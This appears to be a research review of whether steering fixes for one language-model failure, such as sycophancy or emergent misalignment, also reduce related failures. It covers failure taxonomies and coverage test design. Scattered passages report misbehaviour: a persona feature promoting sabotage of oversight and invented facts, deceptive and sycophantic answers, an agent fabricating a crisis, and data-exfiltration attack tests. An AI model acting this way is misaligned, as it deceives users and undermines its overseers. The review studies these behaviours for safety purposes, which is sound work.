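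Features in crowded regions also tend to be easier to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest steering strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They found a rank correlation of up to −0.55 between crowding and that strength. They suggest that pushing one feature also pushes its neighbours, which then contribute to the effect. If so, the features that are easiest to steer may also have the widest side effects, which would help coverage if the neighbours represent related failures. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

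Predicting whether a fix will work on its own target seems to be much easier. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's final output step to its activations at earlier layers and counted how often this already gave the correct next word. On five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked across 24 sets of simple concepts. These were one-word completions, such as naming a continent, so the method may work less well on sycophancy. Still, a developer could use it to discard weak fixes before testing their side effects.

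### Overlap between failure subspaces

A measure from robot control deals with the symmetry problem in a different way. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, worked with models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. For each task, they recorded activations from successful and failed attempts and summarised each set as a matrix called a conceptor:

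*C* = *R*(*R* + *a*⁻²*I*)⁻¹

Here *R* is the covariance matrix of the activations, *I* is the identity matrix, and *a* is a setting that controls how much variance a direction needs to be mostly kept. Along a direction with variance λ, the conceptor multiplies an activation by λ/(λ + *a*⁻²), which is close to 1 if the activations vary a lot in that direction and close to 0 if they hardly vary. A conceptor is therefore a soft projection onto a subspace. The fix keeps directions prominent in successes and suppresses those prominent in failures.

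They then applied the fix for one task, the source, to a different task, the target. To predict whether it would help, they used the two failure conceptors to compute

containment = tr(*C*ₛ*C*ₜ) / tr(*C*ₛ²)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is roughly the share of the source's failure subspace that lies inside the target's. Suppose the source failure occupies a single dimension and the target failure occupies that dimension and one more. If the conceptors were exact projections, containment would be 1 from source to target, but only 1/2 if the tasks swapped roles.

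Containment had a correlation of 0.30 with the gain in success rate across ten tasks in one simulator and 0.49 across seven tasks in another, so it accounted for about 9% and 24% of the variation. The same measure computed from successes had almost no correlation with the gain (below 0.13 in absolute value), which suggests that shared failures, rather than shared successes, allow a fix to transfer.

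This result is uncertain for two reasons. Opening a drawer succeeded in 53% of unsteered attempts in the main results, yet the transfer table lists a borrowed fix as adding 60 percentage points, which would take the success rate above 100%. Several other entries have the same problem, so either the transfer experiment used different baselines or the table contains errors. In the second simulator, the fix from a coffee-making task was the best one to borrow for five of the six other tasks, so it may work well regardless of its overlap with the target.

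Containment would also need changes before a developer could use it to predict coverage. It measures how much of the source failure lies inside the target, but coverage seems to depend more on the reverse, which is how much of the neighbouring failure lies inside the subspace the fix removes. Containment can differ between the two directions, but it can never be negative, so it cannot predict that a fix will make another failure worse.

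### Distance from the harmful training data

Other researchers have tried to predict how far a failure spreads. Li and colleagues asked which prompts would bring out misbehaviour in a model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice. Using only the original model, they averaged its activations over the harmful training data to get a centre μ, and gave each new prompt *x* a distance from it:

distance(*x*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), μ)

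They then fine-tuned the models and had a judge score the harmfulness of the models' replies to 822 prompts from real users on a scale from 0 to 100. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the reply tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts had little tendency to produce more harmful replies to begin with.

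The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance would predict the reply to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. In the advice datasets, though not in insecure code, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to suggest something harmful.

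Distance no longer predicted harmfulness when a question's wording changed but its meaning stayed the same. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness score by more than 50 points, but distance correlated with these changes at only −0.06 to −0.12. For paraphrases, the correlation ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction fitted to the misaligned model's own scores had higher correlations, at 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. But fitting it requires a misaligned model, so it cannot serve as a warning before training.

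The pattern also depends on what caused the misbehaviour. The average correlation was −0.75 for four models fine-tuned on insecure code. For the original models, it was −0.08 with a system prompt containing instructions to be evil, and +0.43 when the prompt included eight examples of harmful answers. Distance therefore predicts the results of a particular kind of training, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to predict the results of steering or ablation.

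### A line relating misbehaviour in two domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more precise regularity. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models did the same in other domains. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, so that some copies learned the behaviour strongly and others hardly at all. For each pair of domains, the copies fell close to a single line:

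Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose, using invented coefficients, that *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.6 for medicine and home repairs. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time has a probit of 1, so the line predicts a probit of −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 for home repairs, or a rate of 54%. If the medical rate is 50%, the prediction is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If it is 16%, the prediction is Φ(−1.1), or 14%.

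The lines explained at least 90% of the variation for all 14 pairs in the main results, but predicting a new model is harder. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. The median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about ten percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the new model's average every time. OLMo-3-7B was an exception to the shared pattern, with a slope from extreme sports to medicine of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

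The pattern for medicine and home repairs also held under the stricter scoring method usually used for emergent misalignment. That method classified far fewer replies as misaligned (4% instead of 25%), but the two rates were still linearly related.

To use the law, a developer needs lines from earlier models and the new model's rate in the training domain, so they can make a prediction only once training is under way. The law is mainly useful for showing which choices affect how far a failure spreads. Most of the training settings moved a model along the line, so the failure spread less only when the model also learned it less well. Training only the last three layers gave a shallower line for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues compared copies that gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain. Those trained in the last three layers had a median of 28 percentage points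 less unsafe advice elsewhere than those trained in the first three.

For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. Models were about as sycophantic in the other domain as in the one they were trained on. For example, a model trained to agree with bad legal ideas agreed with bad financial ideas about as often.

They also tested whether steering follows the same pattern. They took a direction from a misaligned copy of Qwen2.5-14B, added it to the original model at one layer at a time, and fitted a line across several steering strengths. The slopes were noisy, especially at layers where steering produced little unsafe advice, and they did not decrease with depth as they had in fine-tuning. How training spreads the failure was therefore a poor predictor of how steering spreads it, even for the same failure in the same model.

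### From the spread of a failure to the reach of a fix

The probit law does not predict what a fix will do, because the points on the line are models that learned the failure to different degrees, and none of them learned it and then received a fix. Suppose a fix lowers unsafe medical advice from 84% to 50%. If the fixed model stayed on the invented line above, unsafe advice about home repairs would fall from 54% to 31%, a coverage of 43% and a relative coverage slightly above 1. But the fix might make the model more careful about medicine alone and leave unsafe advice about home repairs at 54%.

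At least one fix has moved a model off such a line. Kaczér and colleagues steered a model while training it on insecure code, which prevented nearly all the misaligned replies to general questions but almost none of those to coding questions. If the model had stayed on the original line, such a large fall in the first rate would have come with a fall in the second.

These predictors are also too narrow to predict coverage in general, because they only predict whether the same failure will appear on new topics, such as unsafe advice about medicine and then about cooking. Neither study trained a model to endorse false claims and then measured how much it flattered users.

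No study appears to have tested directly whether the spread of a failure predicts the reach of its fix, but two come close. In *Behavioral Couplings*, steering towards one behaviour brought out a second only if earlier training had linked them. Without that training, the second behaviour appeared in 0% of replies at every layer and strength tested, even when the steering direction was recomputed for that model. So a link formed in training can determine which behaviours steering affects. This may not hold for fixes, which steer away from a behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt's results show that a direction can cause misalignment even when removing it does not cure it.

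The other is the ablation experiment by Li and colleagues, where removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model made a medical model more misaligned. By their distance measure, the insecure-code data are much further from the general test prompts than the advice datasets are. Soligo's fixes, by contrast, transferred between models trained on different kinds of advice. These results are consistent with fixes transferring best between failures learned from similar data. But the evidence is one failed transfer and a few successful ones, in different models, and the datasets differ in format as well as in distance.

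Mukherjee and colleagues already have most of what a direct test would need. For each pair of domains, researchers could build a fix from the model's behaviour in the training domain, apply it, and measure its coverage in the other domain. If fixes spread across domains the way failures do, pairs with steeper lines should have higher relative coverage. A fix built on sycophantic legal advice should then remove nearly as much sycophancy about finance, while a fix built on unsafe medical advice should remove less of the unsafe advice about home repairs. To test coverage in the fuller sense, researchers would repeat this with two different failures, such as false agreement and flattery, instead of two domains.

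## Defining failure types by mechanism, by behaviour or by response to a fix

Predicting which failures a fix will cover depends partly on how those failures are divided into types. Suppose a fix removes most false agreement but doesn't reduce flattery. If these are two failure types, the fix has corrected its target but doesn't cover a related failure. If both belong to a single type, "sycophancy", the fix has only partly corrected its target.

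Researchers could group two failures together because they have the same cause inside the model, because they look alike from the outside, or because the same fixes change them. These criteria can give quite different categories, even for the same model.

### The case for mechanism

A fix acts on causes, so a developer who wants to predict which failures it will cover has reason to sort failures by cause. Sorting them by symptom can separate failures that share a cause and group together failures with unrelated causes.

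*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an AI agent system that serves as a personal assistant, running about 40 scheduled jobs and messaging the results to its user. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that the automated checks missed. Wu first sorted them by the job or file that failed, but dropped that scheme because the same mistakes kept turning up in unrelated jobs.

One such mistake was to read a language model's output by line position. Whenever the model left out a line, the program put every later field in the wrong place. Fixing only the affected job would have left the same weakness elsewhere, so Wu made a general rule against reading output by position and wrote a scanner that checks the whole codebase for violations. Local repairs were less effective. For example, two days after Wu fixed a missing import in one place, an automated tool introduced the same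 mistake in eight others. None of the mistakes that had their own scanner recurred during the study.

Another incident shows that a symptom can be misleading. A malformed character broke a request, and the error messages were stored in a cache where a language model expected research notes. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that never happened. The user saw a hallucination, and a developer who sorted failures by appearance might have tried to make the model more truthful. The most important repair was a one-line code change that kept error messages out of the data.

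This is good evidence that causes are a better guide to repairs than locations, at least in this system. But Wu did not compare mechanism with behaviour, and sorted the incidents with an AI collaborator and without independent annotators. Wu could trace an error through readable code, whereas researchers studying a language model have to infer the mechanism from experiments and may get it wrong.

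### The case for behaviour

A model harms users through its behaviour. Flattery that persuades someone to publish a bad novel does the same harm whichever attention heads produced it. Anyone can also look for flattery in any model, including one whose activations they cannot inspect. Even in Wu's system, people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd.

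Behavioural categories can also carry over to new models. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) ran 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed and grouped them mainly by which models failed them. Most of the resulting 25 clusters mixed tasks from different benchmarks. For example, some science questions were grouped with arithmetic problems.

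Saban then left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the others, and predicted which clusters the omitted model would fail more than half the time. Copying the results of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. The clusters also made testing more efficient. Using 50 tasks chosen to cover them, the estimated ranking of a model's weaknesses had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks.

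These results concern models' abilities, so they may not extend to sycophancy or deception. The omitted models were also similar in ability to the rest, and results for individual models varied widely. Some of the failures may not be real. Saban counted 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of mostly basic Python exercises, as universal failures. Leading models normally do far better than that, so faulty scoring seems a likely cause.

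The larger problem for coverage is that Saban predicted the failures of new models, not the effects of fixes. The same models can fail two tasks for different reasons. Every small model might fail both a hard chemistry question and a hard geometry problem, but teaching a model chemistry won't improve its geometry.

Behavioural labels also depend on how the behaviour is measured. Saban analysed tests in which attackers tried to make AI agents send out private data. In one family of attacks, a judge model counted 73% to 100% of the attempts as successful, although the test environment recorded no network commands. The agents had described the malicious script without running it. A developer who trusted the judge would have tried to fix a failure that had not occurred.

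### Two ways of dividing sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) divides sycophancy by what people notice. In three studies, 877 people read conversations with a chatbot and rated it on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery." The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce 30 statements to eight in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

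People trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies that used the final scale) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. A single sycophancy score would hide these differences, which matter when choosing a fix. A developer might welcome a fix for false agreement that also reduced obsequiousness, but not one that also made the model less enthusiastic.

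The scale also has a general factor, which accounted for 70% of the variation in total scores in one study and 61% in the other. The chatbots were instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery varied together by design. The general factor is therefore not good evidence of a common cause. The ratings would be correlated even if the model produced the two behaviours separately, which is what Vennemeyer and colleagues found when they varied them independently.

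Jain and colleagues instead defined modes of sycophancy by their possible causes, combining traits from a model of human personality. Agreeing out of warmth, for instance, combines gentleness, flexibility and dependence with low prudence. They then asked a judge model which of five instructions had produced each reply. It was right 57.8% of the time, whereas a probe identified the modes perfectly from the activations. The judge recognised approval-seeking in 72% of cases, warmth in 49% and conflict avoidance in only 19%, about the same as guessing.

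The categories in the two schemes therefore don't correspond one to one. Approval-seeking replies contain flattery, so they would probably score as obsequious on the scale. Warmth and conflict avoidance would both show up mostly as uncritical agreement, so a developer using only the scale could not tell them apart.

A developer may not need to distinguish the three modes. They share a dominant direction and much of their mechanism, and nobody has shown that they respond to different fixes. Jain and colleagues describe the names as convenient handles. If the distinction affects neither users nor fixes, it may still be scientifically interesting, but adding it to a list of failure types would not make the list more useful.

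### Grouping failures by what moves them together

A developer could also ignore causes and appearances, and put two failures in the same category if the same fixes make both more common or both less common. Of the three options, this is the closest to what coverage measures. The data can come from a cross-effect matrix, in which two behaviours that respond alike will have similar columns.

Ong and colleagues tested whether the geometry of steering directions would give the same categories without the measurements. They clustered the behaviours once by how closely their directions aligned and once by the measured effects of steering. They compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which checks, for every pair of behaviours, whether both groupings put the pair together or both keep it apart:

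index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

On the first measure, identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The second measure, the crossing rate, compares the two groupings drawn as trees. The trees sit side by side, and a line joins each behaviour in one to the same behaviour in the other. The crossing rate is the number of times these lines cross, divided by the maximum possible. Unrelated trees have a rate near 0.5, and lower values mean a better match.

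| Model | Adjusted Rand index | Crossing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The groupings barely match on any model. Qwen has the highest index, 0.20, but also the worst crossing rate, so even its score is weak evidence of a real correspondence. A developer who sorted failures by the cosine between their directions could learn little from the categories about which failures change together.

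The cosine between two directions is only a rough proxy for a shared mechanism, so this doesn't show that mechanism is the wrong basis for categories.

Categories based on measured effects also have problems. Most of the variation in the matrices comes from the elaborate-versus-terse pattern, so the clearest category would be "behaviours that change when replies get fuller". Ong and colleagues found that the remaining patterns had no stable identity, so they are a poor basis for naming further types. The categories would also differ between models. On Qwen, strictness in refusing requests was more closely tied to elaboration than 79% of behaviours were, but on Gemma-3-4B the figure was only 27%.

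The matrices are fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt them from separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86. This agreement came mainly from the average effect for each pair of behaviours. On Gemma-3-4B, the part of an effect specific to one kind of prompt, such as coding or emotional support, had a correlation of only 0.28 between halves. Categories built from these matrices may therefore describe a model's average response to steering but be wrong about the setting a developer cares about.

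### Sorting by the point of repair

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) also organises failures around repairs, but does not measure the effect of every fix. Its method, AdaMAST, uses language models to read records of an agent system's runs, list the recurring failures and sort them by where a developer would intervene. A developer would fix system-level failures by repairing the software around the agents, role-specific failures by changing one agent's role, and domain-specific failures by adding knowledge of the task. For example, a programming agent needs more knowledge of the task if it always takes the best immediate step on a problem where this doesn't work.

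Cemri and colleagues avoid saying that they "infer" a taxonomy because the word implies that a true one exists, and they think none does. They listed failures in six domains and found that, for an average pair of domains, only 14% of the distinct failures across the two lists appeared on both. This low overlap is a good reason not to use one fixed list for every system. It is weaker evidence that no true taxonomy exists, since each system could have its own true taxonomy, and two lists might describe the same failure in different words.

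The lists seem useful. On a set of software problems, an agent solved 60% when it reflected on its mistakes in free text, 68% with an older fixed list of failures, and 70% with a list made for it. Most of the gain therefore came from having any list of named failures. There is less evidence that dividing the list by point of repair helps. Compared with an unsorted list of the same failures, the divided list scored 3.3 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 1.7 higher on another, and neither difference was statistically conclusive.

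AdaMAST also sorts failures by where someone expects a repair to work. Before accepting a list of failure types, it checks that four language models apply the list consistently, but all four could label a failure as needing more task knowledge and be wrong. The equivalent for steering would be to label flattery "fixable at layer 20" before anyone had tried steering there.

### Psychiatry's attempt to move beyond symptoms

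Psychiatrists have faced much the same choice. The main American diagnostic manual, the DSM, has defined disorders by groups of symptoms since 1980. As First (2012) recalls in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, researchers widely assumed that they would find the biology behind each group and then define disorders by laboratory tests. After 30 years, they had found no gene or biological marker useful for diagnosis. First attributes this mostly to the difficulty of the problem, but thinks the symptom categories also contributed.

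If a fifth of the people with a diagnosis share a cause, a perfect marker for that cause will appear in only a fifth of the patients, and a study of the whole group may miss it. A steering direction computed from mixed examples of sycophancy could have the same problem, because it would average over any separate causes of the examples.

In 2010, Insel and colleagues wrote that the boundaries of the symptom categories had "not been predictive of treatment response" (quoted in *Situated Psychopathology*). This complaint bears even more directly on coverage. The US National Institute of Mental Health had by then started an alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which encourages research on dimensions of biology and behaviour that cut across the existing disorders (Cuthbert and Insel, 2013, *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*). *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris,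 Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) gives reward learning and attention as examples of functions whose disruption researchers can study this way.

Finding a mechanism has sometimes changed the categories. *The many-to-many problem of endophenotypes in psychiatry* gives the examples of Wilson's disease and anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, which moved from psychiatry to neurology after researchers identified reliable biological markers. Wilson's disease is a build-up of copper in the body, so doctors can treat it by removing the copper, whatever symptoms the patient has.

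But most psychiatric disorders have not turned out like this. *Addiction spectrum disorder* argues that the genes and brain networks involved in different disorders overlap too much to separate the disorders clearly. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* points out that the Research Domain Criteria are still a research framework, not a diagnostic system. Kuntz (2026) writes in *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials* that the field now finds it easier to detect biological signals than to agree on definitions and standards of analysis or to validate the signals independently.

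Interpretability researchers also struggle to share definitions, because two groups studying "the sycophancy direction" may have used different examples, layers and models.

Returning to symptoms would not avoid the problem either. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* observes that critics who want to abandon the DSM's categories usually keep its symptoms and examine them much less closely. Saban's judge model misclassified a description of an attack as the attack itself, which shows that identifying what a model did can also require interpretation.

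### Whether mechanisms can settle where categories divide

Some philosophers think of categories such as diseases as clusters of properties that a mechanism keeps together. On this view, researchers could settle an argument about categories by finding the mechanisms. Craver (2009) doubts this in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, arguing that convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define a category, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

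Jain and colleagues could define a mode of sycophancy in language models by its directions in the residual stream or by the attention heads that produce it. For approval-seeking, one such mode, adding a few directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the measured shift, which suggests it has a compact mechanism of its own. But they found no attention head specific to it. Approval-seeking therefore counts as a separate mechanism when defined by its directions, but as part of a general one when defined by attention heads.

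It is similarly hard to decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type. The modes overlap so much that someone who wants a broad fix would reasonably call them one mechanism with variations. Someone who wants to preserve the model's warmth would call them several. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the two people want the categories for different purposes.

Wu's taxonomy shows that it can be unclear where a mechanism ends. Wu describes fabrication, one of the five classes, as a chain in which a failure from another class gives a language model the wrong content and the model turns it into a plausible story. The invented Hugging Face crisis could therefore be classified by the malformed character, the misdirected error messages or the model's fabrication. Wu chose fabrication, which makes sense for warning users, but the most important repair was to the error messages.

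The measurement method can also change the label. When Jain and colleagues looked at the model's neutral replies, the activations were closest to conflict avoidance in 85% of cases, while the text was closest to approval-seeking in 54%. Similarly, emergent misalignment directions seemed to group by the format of the training data until Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the activations.

None of this makes mechanisms arbitrary. Removing a direction either reduces flattery or doesn't, whatever anyone calls the direction. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (Kendler, Zachar and Craver, 2011) rejects a single defining essence for each disorder, but it also objects to treating disorders as purely social constructions, because this leaves out shared physiological mechanisms. It favours defining disorders as clusters held together by mechanisms. So one can accept that convention affects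 the boundaries and still think that mechanisms make some categories better than others.

A label based on mechanism may hold for only one model. Giving in on facts and giving in on opinions look like one failure in Gemma and more like two in Llama. This rules out a universal list of failure types, but a developer can still define them by mechanism for each model, just as a doctor can find different causes for the same cough in two patients.

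If we define a failure type by its response to a fix, as the set of failures that the fix reduces, then every fix covers its whole failure type by definition, and saying that it does so predicts nothing. This definition also groups failures that have nothing in common except that they respond to the same fix. Aspirin relieves headaches and helps to prevent some strokes, but that doesn't make them one disease. Similarly, several unrelated failures might become less common just because a fix makes replies shorter.

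De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* treats response to treatment as one of several properties that a disease's mechanism explains, along with its symptoms, biological signature and prognosis. On this view, a shared response to a fix is evidence that two failures belong together, but it doesn't define them as the same. A developer could group a language model's failures by their responses to one set of fixes, then test whether the grouping predicts the effect of a fix built in a different way. If it does, the developer has learned something beyond the responses used to form the groups.

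### When to record behaviour and mechanism separately

The simplest way to keep the advantages of both kinds of definition is to record each failure in two layers. The first layer names the failure by its behaviour and specifies the prompts and scoring used to measure it. The second records what researchers know about its cause in a specific model version and how it has responded to fixes there. Researchers can then use the second layer to predict which failures a fix will cover, and the first to state which ones it covers, since the first describes what users experience.

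This differs from the Research Domain Criteria, which define a disruption jointly by behaviour and biology. Keeping the layers separate allows the same failure to be classified differently in each, as will often happen with language models. It also means that a new finding about mechanism doesn't change what earlier coverage figures measured.

The second layer is most useful when one behaviour has several causes. A misconception and a deception can produce the same false answer, but an honesty fix has a reasonable chance of correcting the deception but not the misconception. A developer who recorded both as "false answers" might conclude that the fix partly works, when it works well on deceptions and hardly at all on misconceptions.

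Defining failures by mechanism also helps when different behaviours share a cause. For example, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o promotes illegal recommendations, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. Few people would have predicted this grouping from the behaviours alone. Once the link is recorded, a developer who builds a fix for one of the three knows to test it on the other two.

When a developer retrains the model, the behavioural tests remain valid, but everything in the second layer becomes provisional. Rechecking that layer takes much less work than redefining every failure type, and it keeps developers from assuming that a link found before retraining still holds.

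The extra layer isn't always worth the effort, for instance when a developer cares about only two failures and can build the fix on examples of both. It can also do harm if people fill it with weak evidence. A note that two failures have "separate mechanisms", based only on a low cosine similarity, could lead someone to skip a test that would have found a serious side effect, so it would be safer to leave the entry blank.

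## How to test a claim of coverage

To fill in such a record, a developer needs a test that the fix could fail. Most of the experiments described so far had other purposes, and researchers chose steering strengths, prompts and controls to suit those purposes. To test coverage, the developer should make these choices before applying the fix.

### Predictions, held-out failures and steering strength

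Before testing the fix, the developer lists the neighbouring failures and writes down how much they expect the rate of each to rise or fall. This matters because, at the usual 5% threshold, a fix that did nothing would still appear to change one or two of 30 failures, and the developer could easily think of reasons afterwards why those were related to the target.

Suppose the fix is meant to stop Gemma-3-12B giving in when a user disputes a fact. Earlier results suggest these predictions:

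| Behaviour | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in on opinions | Falls by about half | In this model, each type's direction also worked on the other type |
| Flattery | Changes by less than 5 points | In other models, steering changed flattery and false agreement separately |
| Repeating misconceptions | Changes by less than 5 points | There is no user opinion to defer to |
| Accepting reliable corrections | Falls slightly; more than 5 points counts against the fix | Other sycophancy fixes reduced this too |

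Flattery and misconceptions are on the list because their rates should not change. If they also fall, the fix is probably doing something general, such as shortening replies. The predicted sizes matter because a developer who predicts only a fall could count a drop from 20% to 19% as a success. Nadaf set a numerical threshold in advance when comparing the persona subspace with one for writing style, counting the two as separate if their overlap was below 0.30.

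The prompts for each behaviour should give the model a chance to show that behaviour without asking for it. Ong and colleagues wrote their prompts this way, and never looked at the side effects in their final matrices when choosing which prompts to keep.

Next, the developer builds the fix without any examples of the neighbouring failures. Holding back only some of them is not enough, because if conversations about opinions helped determine the direction, a good result on new opinion prompts shows only that the fix works on one of its own targets. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, most of the over-refusal fixes used refusals of harmful requests as examples, yet they still weakened those refusals when the prompts included jailbreaks.

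The developer should then choose the layer and strength using only the target failure. Someone who tries ten settings and reports the one that most reduces a related failure has up to a 40% chance of a false positive at the 5% significance threshold. Tan and colleagues avoided this by using 40% of each dataset to compute the direction, 10% to choose settings and 50% for the final test.

One workable rule is to steer at the lowest strength that removes 80% of the target failure while the text stays coherent. Ong and colleagues counted text as coherent if it did not become too repetitive and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to the unsteered model, rose by no more than 20%. They later found that they had steered three behaviours on Gemma-3-4B at 2.5 times the strength this rule allowed, and they warn that those effects may be inflated.

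### Comparisons and checks

A neighbouring failure could fall for several reasons, so the developer needs more than one comparison. Random directions of the same length, applied at the same layer and strength, show how much any disturbance would change the failure. By luck alone, a fix has a 1 in 20 chance of reducing the failure more than all of 19 random directions do. To meet a 5% threshold shared among 30 neighbouring failures, it would have to outperform 599 random directions, so it makes sense to save this check for the most important effects. The developer should also test a direction for an unrelated behaviour, because random directions would not have exposed the problem with the Kantian and utilitarian directions.

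The developer can also compare the fix with a written instruction, such as telling the model to keep its answer unless the user gives a good reason to change it. If the instruction reduces both failures as much as the fix does, with no more side effects, the developer gains little by intervening on the model's internals.

The developer should also build a fix for the neighbouring failure itself and compare it with the borrowed fix, which is the comparison behind Tan and colleagues' relative steerability. Suppose the borrowed fix removes 10% of the failure. If the purpose-built fix removes 12%, the failure is hard to steer with this method, and the borrowed fix works almost as well as the purpose-built one. If the purpose-built fix removes 80%, the borrowed fix leaves most of what the method could remove.

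Checks on coherence and general ability can reverse a conclusion about coverage. One of the fixes in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* raised Qwen-7B's safety score on harmful requests from 0.88 to 0.93. If we treat one minus this score as the failure rate, the fix seems to cover 42% of the harmful replies. But it doesn't count as coverage by the definition used here, because the model's fluency collapsed and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 62% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

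The developer also needs to measure wanted behaviour close to the target, such as accepting true claims, on both ordinary and difficult prompts. If the test uses multiple-choice questions, the result should hold for every answer position. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour they were steering towards, but steering still often worked better for one letter than for the other.

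Researchers should test transfer in both directions, by building a fix on each failure and measuring its effect on the other. The two effects can have opposite signs, and showing a double dissociation requires both measurements. Testing the second direction adds only one more fix to the experiment.

Finally, the developer repeats the test on another model. Ong and colleagues found a similar overall pattern of side effects in all three models, but the behaviours with the most side effects differed between models. If the fix involves training, the developer should repeat the training too.

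### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts depends on the failure rates before and after the fix. Call these *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold, each arm of the test (with and without the fix) needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 20% to 10%, the two terms in the brackets are about 0.99 and 0.42. The square of their sum is 1.99, and dividing that by 0.01 gives 199 prompts.

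Testing 30 neighbouring failures requires a stricter significance threshold. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 30, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.14 and roughly doubles the number of prompts needed. The table shows how many prompts each arm needs to detect a fix that halves a failure.

| Failure rate before and after | One neighbouring failure | After correcting for 30 |
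|---|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | 82 | about 165 |
| 20% → 10% | 199 | about 400 |
| 10% → 5% | 435 | about 880 |
| 2% → 1% | about 2,300 | about 4,700 |

Coverage is 50% in every row, but a test with 400 prompts per arm would usually miss it when the starting rate is 2%. A low starting rate also makes the estimate unstable, because that rate is the denominator of coverage. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero, which is a sensible rule for both coverage and relative coverage.

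A developer can raise the starting rate by choosing prompts that bring out the failure, but the replies used to choose them will overstate that rate. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of producing flattery, and the developer collects one reply to each and keeps only the prompts that produced it. If the model answers those prompts again with no fix, about 20% of the replies will contain flattery. A developer who took the starting rate to be 100% would conclude that doing nothing has a coverage of 80%. To avoid this error, the developer can choose the prompts first and then measure the starting rate on new replies from the unfixed model.

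Using the same prompts in both arms can reduce the number needed. If the fix corrects the reply to 15% of the prompts and introduces a failure in 5%, the failure rate still falls by ten points, but a paired test needs about 155 prompts instead of 199 per arm.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Asking one question 100 times does not provide 100 independent pieces of evidence, because some questions bring out a failure much more than others. With *k* questions and *m* replies to each, the effective sample size is

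*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how much more alike replies to the same question are than replies to different questions. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they are identical. Studies of emergent misalignment often ask eight standard questions 100 times each. If ρ is 0.3, those 800 replies are worth about 26 independent ones, and even unlimited replies to the same eight questions would be worth no more than 27. A developer who wants more precision should therefore write more prompts. Prompts made from one template may also need to count as a group.

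Tests that find no failures have the same problem. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, so if the rate was 2% before the fix, the fix may have only halved it.

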